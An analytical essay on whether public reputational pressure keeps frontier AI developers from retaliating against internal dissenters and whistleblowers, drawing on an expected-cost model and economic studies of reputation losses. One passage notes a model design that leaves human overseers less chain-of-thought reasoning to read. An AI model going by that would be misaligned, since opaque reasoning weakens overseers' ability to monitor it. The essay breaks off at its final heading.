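# How public reputational pressure affects AI developers' responses to internal dissent and whistleblowers

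## Dissent, retaliation and how publicity could restrain an employer

Employees at companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes think their employer is doing something wrong or dangerous. Some argue the point in meetings, while others sign open letters, go to a regulator or a journalist, or resign and say why. Such disputes have occurred at several of the largest AI developers since 2020, and a number of them ended with the critic out of a job and the two sides disagreeing about why.

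The law protects dissenters and whistleblowers only in some cases, so much of the hope of protecting them rests on publicity. If a company punishes a critic or dismisses a warning that later proves right, its staff, customers and investors may think worse of it, as may lawmakers. Executives who expect this may decide not to punish the critic, or may take the warning more seriously. People who follow the industry disagree about how often that happens.

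*Internal dissent* is objection by current staff to their employer's conduct or plans, whether voiced inside the organisation or publicly. *Whistleblowing* is when a current or former member of an organisation reports conduct they think is wrong or dangerous to someone who may be able to act on it. A researcher who argues against a product launch in a meeting is dissenting but not whistleblowing. A former employee who reports such conduct to a regulator is a whistleblower but no longer an internal dissenter. An employee who posts alarming test results online is both.

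*Retaliation* is harm that an employer does to a person because that person raised a concern, for example dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. The motive is the hardest part to prove, because people who raise concerns can also break rules or do poor work, and the evidence of motive is usually in managers' heads and private messages. A *pretext* is a stated reason for a dismissal that is not the real one. *Reputational cost* is what an organisation loses when staff, recruits, customers, investors or lawmakers think worse of it. It excludes fines and damages, which are counted separately so that no loss is counted twice.

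### What staff know and outsiders do not

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders see its finished products and the documents it chooses to publish, while staff also see models before release, failed tests, design choices and the arguments about those tests and choices.

A 2026 design change at OpenAI illustrates the gap. The company's models work through problems in a written scratchpad, the chain of thought, which safety researchers read for signs of what a model is trying to do. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the new design lets a model compute for longer before it writes each piece of that text. This seems to make the models more capable, and it may leave human overseers much less to read. Developers guard their model designs closely,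 so employees were best placed to object early, but a model is not illegal just because its reasoning is hard to follow.

Research that a company decides not to publish is a similar case. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarizes a December 2025 Wired report that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy for its employer. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, responded in a memo that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Whoever is right, a company may lawfully withhold its own findings, and hardly anyone outside it would know to ask for them.

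Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations, so it is poorly suited to employees who warn of grave but lawful risks. In 2024, TIME magazine drew a contrast with finance, where the US government protects people who report breaches and they can collect a share of some fines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, told the magazine that existing protections did not cover AI staff because there were hardly any rules for a developer to break. California, Illinois and New York have since passed AI laws, which weakens his point, but a grave risk can still be lawful.

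Contracts can also restrict staff who want to tell outsiders about a lawful risk. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids someone to reveal the company's non-public information, and Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders both said that the leading developers wrote theirs so broadly that speaking about safety at all became risky. Saunders argued that people cannot hold an organisation to account for something nobody is allowed to describe. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, took nearly the opposite view, writing that safety work depends on colleagues trusting safety staff to keep their confidences, and that public warnings damage that trust. This objection is serious because safety researchers cannot do much if the rest of the company has stopped talking to them. But it assumes that the people who receive the confidences will act on them, and dissenters usually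 complain that this did not happen.

### The employer's choice as an inequality

When a manager is deciding whether to punish a dissenter, for example by dismissal, one consideration is the gain (G) from removing or silencing that person. This gain includes an end to the argument, better protection of the company's secrets, and any silence the punishment produces among colleagues.

Against G stands a reputational cost, which arrives only if two things happen. The punishment has to become public, with probability p. The audience, having heard of it, then has to believe that it was retaliation, with probability q. If both happen the company loses an amount L, so the expected reputational cost is p times q times L. There is also an expected legal cost, S, made up of damages, settlements and lawyers' fees, each weighted by how likely it is. S stands outside the product because a court can award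 damages in a case that no newspaper covers. If leaving the person alone counts as zero, punishment pays when

**G > p·q·L + S**

As an invented example, with amounts in millions of dollars, let G = 2, p = 0.5, L = 8 and S = 0. If q = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 8 = 1.6, which is less than the gain of 2, so punishment is profitable. If q = 0.6, the expected loss is 2.4 and punishment is not profitable. The break-even point is q = G/(p·L) = 2/4 = 0.5, so with these figures the manager's decision depends on whether outsiders are more likely than not to believe the critic.

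The expected loss is the product of p, q and L, so a large L does not deter an employer if p or q is small enough. If the scandal were ten times as damaging (L = 80) but exposure were a tenth as likely (p = 0.05), the expected loss at q = 0.4 would still be 1.6.

The term q measures what people believe, which can be wrong. An employer with a good name may retaliate and suffer no loss, while one with a bad name may suffer the full loss L for dismissing someone over real misconduct. This gives the second employer a reason to keep people it has good grounds to dismiss. Publicity is therefore less accurate than a court at distinguishing retaliation from justified dismissal.

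The inequality also wrongly treats a company as one decision-maker. A manager who is tired of the arguments gets much of G personally, while L falls on the whole firm, perhaps a year later and on someone else's budget. Publicity restrains that manager only if someone more senior expects the loss and has the power to overrule them.

Nobody inside a company calculates these numbers, and outsiders can only guess at them, although economists have estimated L for some kinds of corporate misconduct. The inequality is more useful for sorting evidence. When a company changes course after bad press, or fails to, we can ask which of the five terms changed.

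### Cheaper ways to escape the loss

An employer can shrink the right-hand side by treating people better, which leaves no punishment to expose. It can also change p or q directly, which is often easier. G can grow for reasons largely unrelated to the merits of the dissenter's complaint. The table starts from the invented figures above and changes one or two at a time.

| Situation | G | p | q | L | S | Expected cost | Does punishment pay? |
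|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical audience | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Audience inclined to believe the critic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | No |
| Same audience, silence agreement in force | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 1.44 | Yes |
| Same audience, dissenter suspected of leaking | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Sceptical audience, some legal risk | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.1 | No |

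Silence agreements lower p. Besides confidentiality terms, an employer can ask for a *non-disparagement clause*, which forbids someone to criticise the company even with facts that are already public. OpenAI for a time tied such a clause to departing employees' *vested equity*, meaning shares or share-like units they had already earned. Saunders told TIME that speaking out might cost him millions of dollars. The tactic can backfire because the agreement itself can become news. People who learn of it have reason to wonder what else they have not heard, which raises q for every later dispute.

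Vague reasons affect q. After a company makes a statement, the audience's odds that it retaliated equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely a retaliating employer is than an innocent one to make that statement. Both kinds of employer will deny retaliation, so a denial doesn't change the odds. Understanding AI observes, in discussing OpenAI, that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it.

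Now suppose, again with invented figures, that an innocent employer would publish a specific and checkable reason half the time, and a retaliating one only a tenth of the time. A retaliating employer is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be vague. A vague statement raises an audience's q from 0.4 to about 0.55, past the break-even point, so it backfires. But innocent employers often have good reasons to be vague too, such as the dismissed person's privacy, a possible lawsuit, or a secret they cannot describe without revealing it. If nearly all of them would say as little, the ratio falls to about 1, q stays near 0.4, and vagueness no longer counts against the employer.

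The audience's prior beliefs about the employer matter at least as much. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers said this was a pretext (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator critical of OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the matter believed the researchers, which he found unsurprising given the company's record. His impression of one online conversation doesn't settle which account is true, but it suggests that past episodes affect what an audience believes about an employer for a long time.

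Leaks raise G, because managers gain more from removing a dissenter whom they also suspect of passing secrets to outsiders. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes how OpenAI, after months of leaks, advertised in early 2024 for an "insider risk investigator". A suspected leak of model designs also led to the 2026 dismissals, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This part of G reflects a real concern. The same report notes that Anthropic gave staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR broad access to its systems but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. Rival companies would pay a great deal for such designs, and even a developer that cared only about safety would want to keep them from people who might use them carelessly.

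This is a problem for anyone who relies on the press, because a leak that embarrasses the company may help them win one argument but also makes the company suspect the next dissenter of leaking.

Publicity can also add to G through a *chilling effect*, in which remaining staff stay silent because of what they saw happen to someone who spoke. A dismissal can only deter colleagues who hear about it, so the news coverage that causes outrage also spreads the warning. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three researchers' worry that OpenAI's public handling of the affair had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted it. An employer who did want it would do best if staff suspected retaliation and outsiders did not, and a vague statement comes fairly close to achieving both.

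### Who can impose the loss

L is a sum over several audiences, which differ in how much they can hurt a company and how much they care about how it treats its staff.

Staff and recruits probably matter most. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and their revenue per employee can be very high. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi cites figures from the company's October 2026 share prospectus showing about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over twelve months. That is an average, so the company would not lose $6.6 million in sales if one engineer left, but it makes the invented L of 8 look small for any episode that drives out a whole team. Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Departing staff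 can also join a competitor. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic within weeks.

The clearest display of this power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days. TIME treated the episode as a lesson in who really governs such a company. It offers dissenters limited comfort, because employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive against a board whose job was oversight, at a time when many of them held equity that a collapse would have wiped out. Staff can impose a very large L, but they may not do so for a colleague who slows the company down.

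Customers could quickly do Anthropic financial damage. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay according to use, and its five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Fortune pointed out in a headline that October that the company owes billions for computing capacity whatever happens, while its customers can leave whenever they like. But customers have little reason to follow a personnel dispute at a supplier unless it reveals something about the product, as when a bank uses an AI model only to write software. Anthropic does worry in the prospectus about its standing with customers, but the cause it describes is hostile action by the US government, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

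Anthropic is structured to give public investors little power over it. Even if they all objected to its treatment of a whistleblower, they could not outvote its seven co-founders on general matters. The company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell Class A shares to the public. Each share carries one vote, but all Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the vote on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the co-founders hold through a company of their own and whose vote they decide by majority among themselves. Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board.

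Fortune traced the design to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times. *Investor Brief* (2026), from the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC, argues that such share classes shielded the founders of social media companies from oversight and so contributed to real harm. For example, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists for years over children's safety before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

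Anthropic defends its insulation from shareholders by arguing that it can then give up profit for safety when the two conflict. This argument has some force for dissenters, because shareholders who want faster growth might be glad to see a cautious researcher leave, and a company that can ignore those shareholders would then be the better employer. The market can still affect the founders, because investors can sell their shares even where they cannot vote. Each founder holds more than 240 million Class A shares, so a one-dollar fall in the share price would take about $240 million off each holding on paper, though the founders have pledged most of that wealth to charity. But Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in the middle of 2026, so it does not need to please investors soon.

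The same structure gives two inside groups a formal say. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it chooses most of the people who can. Employees other than the founders may hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no claim on profits. Zvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, Anthropic's staff have some formal power in addition to being able to threaten to leave.

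Lawmakers are the least predictable audience. Engadget reports that the October 2026 dismissals caught their attention, and KJZZ reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation earlier in the year did too. Governments can also inflict larger losses than any other audience. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the restrictions ended. That measure had nothing to do with how Anthropic treats its staff. Lawmakers' displeasure follows politics at least as much as conduct, and an employer who cannot predict what will provoke it has little reason to behave better to avoid it.

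When lawmakers do respond to a scandal, they tend to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. A company that silences a warning therefore shares the eventual harm with its rivals, so L, as the company counts it, is smaller than the total harm.

### The case that pressure works

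Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in late 2026 that pressure from inside and outside AI companies has a remarkable record for the modest effort behind it. This pressure comes from staff who object loudly or resign in public, journalists who investigate, and experts who explain what a company has done and why it is wrong. Wiblin argues that it works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear their staff will decide they are the "bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Wiblin also argues that AI is now moving faster than legislation, so public anger may be the only check that arrives in time.

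The two reasons lead to different predictions. If pressure works through executives' goodwill, it does so by informing them of something they had missed or underrated, and it should work best when it is accurate and civil, even in private. If it works through fear, it should succeed only where people might really leave. In the inequality, Wiblin's explanation based on fear means that L is large and comes mostly from staff. What happened to Altman in 2023 and Leike's move in 2024 make that plausible.

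But a threat to leave is weaker when researchers have nowhere better to go. Wiblin's own examples include serious scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a few weeks of one another. A researcher who is disgusted with one of them but finds the other two no better may well stay, especially while holding unsold equity. Simultaneous scandals across the industry could therefore weaken the pressure on each company, and fear of losing talent would most restrain a developer that looks clearly worse than its competitors.

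The record is harder to interpret than Wiblin allows. When a company reverses a policy after an outcry, journalists report it and campaigners remember it, but if the outcry fades and nothing changes, there is no event to report. Disputes settled confidentially never enter the record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff raise a hundred serious objections in a year, ten become public, and the company gives way in six of those ten. An observer of the news would see a success rate of six in ten, but if the company gave way in none of the other ninety, the rate over all objections is six in a hundred.

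Wiblin could fairly reply that pressure can only act on what people know about, so six in ten is the right figure. That holds for a campaigner deciding whether to draw more attention to a case already in the news, provided the ten are typical. They may not be, because people with strong evidence and savings are more likely to go public. The lower figure is more accurate for an employee who is deciding whether to raise a concern and cannot know whether anyone outside the company will ever hear of it.

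Publicity can also prevent retaliation without leaving a public trace. An executive who wanted to dismiss a critic may have dropped the idea for fear of headlines, which is the effect advocates of publicity hope for. The public record therefore omits both quiet punishments and quiet acts of restraint, and nobody knows which are more common. Counting known successes cannot settle whether publicity *reliably* restrains employers. But known cases in which a company punished a critic despite obvious publicity can show that it sometimes fails to, if the evidence of motive is good enough.

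### Four kinds of response

It is also hard to decide what should count as a success. The inequality covers how a company treats a dissenter but not what it does about the warning, and an employer can easily keep a dissenter in their job while ignoring everything they say. Pressure can produce four kinds of response, and a company may give any one of them without the others.

- **A statement.** The company apologises, explains itself or promises to do better. This costs little, and it may satisfy an audience that has other things to think about.
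- **A change of written rules.** The company rewrites a contract, a policy or a reporting procedure. Outsiders can check the text if it is public, though not whether managers follow it.
- **A remedy for the person harmed.** This might be reinstatement, back pay, the return of withheld shares or release from a silence agreement. Often only the person concerned can confirm it.
- **A change in the practice complained of.** The company delays the launch, runs the missing test or publishes the withheld finding. A dissenter usually wanted this in the first place, and it is the hardest to verify from outside, for the same reason that the warning had to come from inside.

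Wiblin's leading example, from late 2026, is a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt the training of a dangerous model, and would have to prove to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin could see why a company with enemies in the Trump administration might want to limit federal discretion, but thought the draft would leave developers largely to decide for themselves when to stop.

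Critics attacked the draft online after it leaked. Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, attributing the problem to communication. Beyond these statements, the company promised to rewrite the language on state powers so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. That would be a real but partial change to what critics had objected to. The promise came within weeks, which supports Wiblin's view that pressure can work quickly. Anthropic had not changed its position on whether a state could order a developer to stop, the point that mattered most to Wiblin.

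## What studies found about reputation losses and retaliation

Because a reputation has no market price, economists use a listed company's share price to estimate L, the loss the company suffers once a scandal is public and people believe it. In an *event study*, they take the company's share return on the day the news broke and subtract the return of the whole market. The difference is the *abnormal return*. If a share falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −5%. Multiplying this by the company's market value on the previous day gives the loss in dollars.

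A share price is roughly what investors think all of a company's future profits are worth today, so a sudden fall shows how much worse they think the future has become. But investors also expect fines and lawsuits. To isolate the reputational part, the researcher subtracts everything else that can be measured:

**Reputation loss = total loss in value − fines − settlements − correction of false information**

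The last term matters when the company has misled investors about its finances. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) gives the example of a firm with $100 of assets on its books, which investors value at 1.5 times that amount, or $150. If its managers overstate the assets by $10, the firm's value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the firm loses that extra $15 even if nobody thinks any worse of it.

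### The cost of false accounts

Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 cases of financial misreporting in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission or the Justice Department took action between 1978 and 2002. Share prices fell by an average of about 25% on the day of the first public sign of trouble, which was most often the company's own admission of irregularities. The 384 firms with enough data together lost $152.5 billion over the days when news of their cases came out.

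| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Class-action settlements | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of inflated value | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |

Reputation losses were therefore about seven and a half times as large as all legal penalties combined. At these average ratios, the firm in the example would lose about $61 of its $165. Of that loss, $15 would come from the correction, about $5 from legal penalties, and the remaining $41 from lost reputation.

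Researchers estimate the reputation loss by subtracting other costs from the total loss, so any cost they fail to subtract inflates the estimate. Karpoff and colleagues deliberately include some costs that most people would not call reputational, such as managers' time spent on the investigation and the expense of new financial controls. They did check the effect of omitting lawyers' costs, and found that even if the firms' unreported defence costs had equalled all their fines and settlements, reputation would still have made up more than half of the loss. A few very large companies also account for much of the totals, so the average firm lost $397 million while the median firm lost only about $21 million.

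A federal agency had taken action in all of these cases. Exposure was certain and the accusation had official backing, so p and q in the inequality were both close to 1. The study therefore gives a fairly clean estimate of L, but not of how much an employer should expect to lose before anyone has found out. Karpoff and colleagues had no count of the firms that misreported and were never caught, so they compared the number of enforcement actions with the number of firms that restated their accounts. There were about 40% as many actions as restatements, which they treat as a very rough guide to the chance of getting caught.

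Karpoff and colleagues also found a pattern relevant to technology companies. Reputation made up a larger share of the loss at firms that spent money on research and development, and at firms whose assets were largely intangible, such as patents and brands. They expected this because such firms rely more on *implicit contracts*, understandings that both sides expect to be kept but that no court would enforce. A researcher who joins a company because managers say they welcome criticism has such a contract. The statistical support is modest, though. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and only the result for research spending held up when they measured the loss in dollars.

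### Pollution, and who gets hurt

For environmental offences, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as the legal penalties. Shareholders seem to have lowered their valuation of the company to account for the fine and clean-up costs, and little else.

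An earlier version, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), examined 283 cases from 1980 to 1991 found through the Wall Street Journal index. Share prices fell by an average of 1.58% on the first report of an allegation and 1.92% on the first report of a formal charge or lawsuit. Fines and damage awards averaged $9.4 million, though half were $600,000 or less. Companies that had to pay for forced clean-up or compliance spent another $60 million on average.

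The 2005 study extended the sample to 478 violations up to 2000, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the investment manager Mirova. Only 148 of them had documented penalties. In the cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the share price fell by only 0.62%. The fall was probably smaller than the legal costs because investors had known about some of the pollution for years and had already allowed for part of those costs, so these figures don't rule out a reputational loss. Event studies have this problem whenever news leaks out slowly, because no single day's price change captures the whole loss. Mirova also points out that relying on one newspaper favours newsworthy cases, and that the sample ends before social media, which may have increased reputational losses since.

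Newer data do not support that last suspicion, at least for pollution. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced the original result, then applied the same analysis to more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. But in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, Jones and Rubin (2001) had also found no significant market response to a broad range of environmental incidents.

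The usual explanation is that misconduct costs a company business when it harms the people the company trades with, because they can respond by changing how they deal with it. A company that cheats its customers loses sales, and one that cheats its lenders has to pay more to borrow. Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company. In the 1999 paper's example, an electroplating firm dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and ruins the catch of fishermen downstream. The fishermen have no purchases to withdraw because they never bought anything from the firm, and its customers still get metal plating as good as before. Jones and Rubin also conclude that firms suffer market losses for harming their customers or suppliers, while penalties for other harm are left to the law.

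This explanation fits other results. A 1993 study by Karpoff and Lott, which the 1999 paper cites, attributed more than 90% of companies' losses from frauds against private parties to reputation. Still, we should be cautious about the size of the contrast, because false accounts deceive investors, who also set the share price that economists use to measure the damage. Pollution may also reveal less about managers' honesty, because it can result from an old plant and bad luck, while false accounts usually mean that someone lied.

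### Which kind of harm is the silencing of safety staff?

A company that punishes a safety researcher for a warning harms a trading partner, because the researcher sells it labour. The researcher's colleagues are trading partners too, and they learn how the company might treat them. Karpoff and colleagues argue in the 1999 paper that a firm that cheats its employees will pay more for labour later.

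If the warning was right and nobody acts on it, others may suffer too. Sometimes these are customers, for instance when a model leaks their data. But the gravest dangers that staff at frontier developers warn about, such as a model that helps someone make biological weapons or escapes human control, would mostly harm people who, like the fishermen, have no contract with the company to cancel.

If the trading-partner explanation is right, publicity should do more to protect dissenters than to get developers to act on their warnings. A developer could limit its reputational loss by paying critics well when they leave and speaking kindly of them, without changing the product. This would help the critics without helping the people they were worried about.

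The 1999 paper sets out the argument that customers, employees and suppliers who dislike pollution might demand better terms from a polluter or avoid it, even when the victims are strangers. On average, share prices showed little sign of this. AI researchers may be more likely to penalise a developer than customers are to penalise an electroplating firm, because many of those who work on safety took the job out of concern for the public, and they and their families would be among the victims of a catastrophe. This is a reason to expect a larger penalty than the pollution studies found, but nobody has measured it.

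Executives can also suffer personal losses that hardly show in the share price. Lel (2023), in *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes*, found that chief executives had fewer opportunities to sit on other companies' boards after the US Environmental Protection Agency took enforcement action against their firms. An ambitious executive may care about this even when shareholders lose almost nothing. But the penalty again followed an official action, and it fell on the chief executive, while the middle manager who wants a troublesome employee gone has less of a public reputation to lose.

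Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle-Blowing*, studied companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial wrongdoing. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around the news, and by 7.3% when managers were accused of manipulating earnings. The accused companies later restated their accounts and faced shareholder lawsuits more often than comparable firms, and they tended to strengthen their corporate governance. This suggests that many of the accusations had substance and that some companies made real changes in response. The study's main weakness is that it includes only accusations that became public, and employees are probably more likely to take the worst cases that far.

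For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 2.8% is $280 million. That loss comes mostly from the accusation, not from the company's mistreatment of the whistleblower. Investors learned that the accounts might be false, and would have sold their shares even if the company had treated the employee well. An employer has less reason to retaliate if retaliation itself causes a loss, but a loss that follows disclosure gives it a reason to stop the disclosure. This second kind of loss therefore adds to G, the gain from silencing someone who has not yet gone public.

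### Whether companies give way

Companies should be more likely to concede to their critics when they expect a large loss, and researchers have tested this mainly on consumer boycotts. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied which boycotted companies conceded to activists. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more media attention, and more likely still when their reputation had already declined. According to King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, 25% of the boycotted firms conceded.

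One in four may seem high, and it is probably too high for boycotts in general. Researchers find boycotts by searching newspapers, so they miss those that got no coverage, whose targets had little reason to respond. However, a boycott is a weak threat in itself, because consumers are slow to change what they buy even when they agree with the cause. King attributes most of a boycott's power to the damage it does to the target's image.

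That damage appears in share prices, but it is small compared with the losses from false accounts. According to BYU News, King and Sarah Soule studied protests against companies over 28 years and found that the average protest lowered the share price by 0.4% to 1.0%, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after. The fall could be much larger for companies that were not usually in the news. Frontier developers are in the news every day, so another critical story may give investors little new information.

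Politicians also react to boycotts. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study of boycotted companies' dealings with Washington. Candidates returned a larger share of the companies' campaign donations, congressional committees invited them to testify less often, and they won fewer government contracts. Politicians can easily return donations or withhold invitations without taking a position on who was right. Losing contracts costs a company money, which could matter to developers that sell to governments.

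McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined what boycotted companies do besides conceding. They studied 221 boycotts of listed companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. For each, they read the company's press releases from the six months before and after the boycott's announcement, and counted those that publicised a good deed, such as a donation, a diversity programme or help after a disaster. The average rose from 2.42 to 3.37, or about 40%. The number of other press releases did not rise, so the companies weren't simply issuing more press releases of every kind. McDonnell and King also compared these companies with others of similar size and reputation that had faced no boycott, to check whether good-deed publicity was growing everywhere.

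None of the press releases that companies issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King take this to mean that the companies were trying to dilute the bad news. Rebutting the accusation would have drawn more attention to it, and conceding would have meant admitting that the activists had a point. An announcement about a school or a hurricane avoids both problems, and journalists covering the boycott may well report it too.

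The increase was larger when the boycott got more press coverage, when the company ranked higher on Fortune magazine's list of admired companies, and when it already regularly publicised its good deeds. But highly regarded companies that had issued many such announcements before the boycott reacted less than their standing would suggest, perhaps because their executives felt safe. If the same holds for AI, a developer with an excellent reputation and years of publicity about its own responsibility might be the hardest to influence through a scandal.

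McDonnell and King counted companies' announcements of good deeds. They did not check whether the companies had done those deeds or had stopped doing what the boycotters objected to. The change in the number of announcements after a boycott also varied widely around the average, from 12 fewer at one company to 17 more at another. So the study shows that companies reliably respond to public pressure, but the response may have nothing to do with the complaint. If a developer criticized for dismissing a safety researcher announced a large grant for safety research at universities, the grant might do a lot of good, but it would not remedy the dismissal or address the researcher's warning.

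King's figure of one in four and the 40% rise in publicity measure different things, so they cannot be compared as rates, but together they suggest that companies prefer to try publicity first. It is inexpensive and leaves executives in control, and they can hope it will be enough. In remarks reported by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, King went further, suggesting that many companies might now do best to wait, because so many face campaigns from the left or the right that a boycott can lead the news one day and vanish the next. The campaigns that work tend to concentrate coverage on a single prominent company.

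### What happens to the people who report

Employees are among the most useful detectors of corporate wrongdoing, and they seem to suffer for reporting it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first exposed frauds at large US companies. In the working-paper version, employees exposed 19% of cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. No single group exposed more than a fifth. Before the accounting reforms of 2002, people whose job was to look for fraud exposed only 35% of the cases.

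In the published paper, 82% of employee whistleblowers whose names were public said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. The figure is based on employees' own accounts, in cases of serious fraud at large companies between 1996 and 2004. It excludes employees who stayed anonymous and those who reported a problem internally and saw it fixed, since those cases never became scandals. Employees who still had good jobs had a strong reason to stay anonymous, so those who were named probably had less to lose.

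Even so, publicity should have offered the most protection in these cases, because the frauds were real and the press was interested. If four in five still say they suffered, fear of bad publicity did not stop all of these employers from retaliating. That fear may have been weaker at the time than it looks in hindsight, because employers often punish someone before the story breaks, while exposure still seems unlikely.

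Surveys include people whose cases never made the news. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. It concluded that the circumstances in which people report predict retaliation better than their personal characteristics do, and employers can change those circumstances. The factors studied were also more strongly related to what people said they would do about wrongdoing than to what they had actually done. A staff survey in which nearly everyone says they would speak up may therefore be a poor guide to how many would. The pooled findings on retaliation are limited because the original studies measured it in different ways, mostly by asking the whistleblower.

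*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli, Near and colleagues, 2008) surveyed military and civilian employees at a large US base. Whistleblowers who lacked support from others reported more retaliation, and women reported more than men. Whistleblowers who had suffered retaliation were more likely to have taken their complaint outside the organisation.

Rehg and colleagues modelled retaliation as a cause of external reporting, the reverse of what the old advice against going outside assumes. People who report externally do tend to describe worse treatment, but an invented example shows how that comparison can mislead. Suppose 100 employees raise a concern internally and the employer punishes 20 of them. Ten of those 20 then go to a regulator or a journalist, and so do 8 of the other 80. The employer had already punished 10 of the 18 who went outside, or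 56%, compared with 10 of the 82 who stayed inside, or 12%. The rate is more than four times as high among those who went outside, even though going outside caused none of the retaliation.

Causation probably runs in both directions, and a survey taken at a single moment cannot separate them. One military base is also a poor model for a technology company, because soldiers cannot simply resign and join a competitor. Anonymity must protect people to some extent, since an employer cannot punish someone it cannot identify, but it protects them much less when only four people could have known the disclosed fact. Once an employer has worked out who the source is, the source might be safer going public by name than remaining a private suspect, because other people would see any punishment. None of these studies directly tests whether going public helps in this situation.

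In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines for other companies, covering more than a thousand listed US companies. Companies whose hotlines were used more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. The natural reading is that staff use a hotline when they trust it, and that managers who hear of problems early can fix them before anyone sues.

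The study cannot prove that the hotline reduced lawsuits, because a well-run company may have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits for other reasons. Most of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace problems, which are easier to resolve than a dispute about whether a model is safe to release. Still, the result suggests that reputational pressure could backfire. If journalists treat a large number of internal complaints as a scandal, a company that worries about its image has a reason to discourage them, even though a lack of complaints tends to precede worse trouble.

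### Applying the results to AI developers

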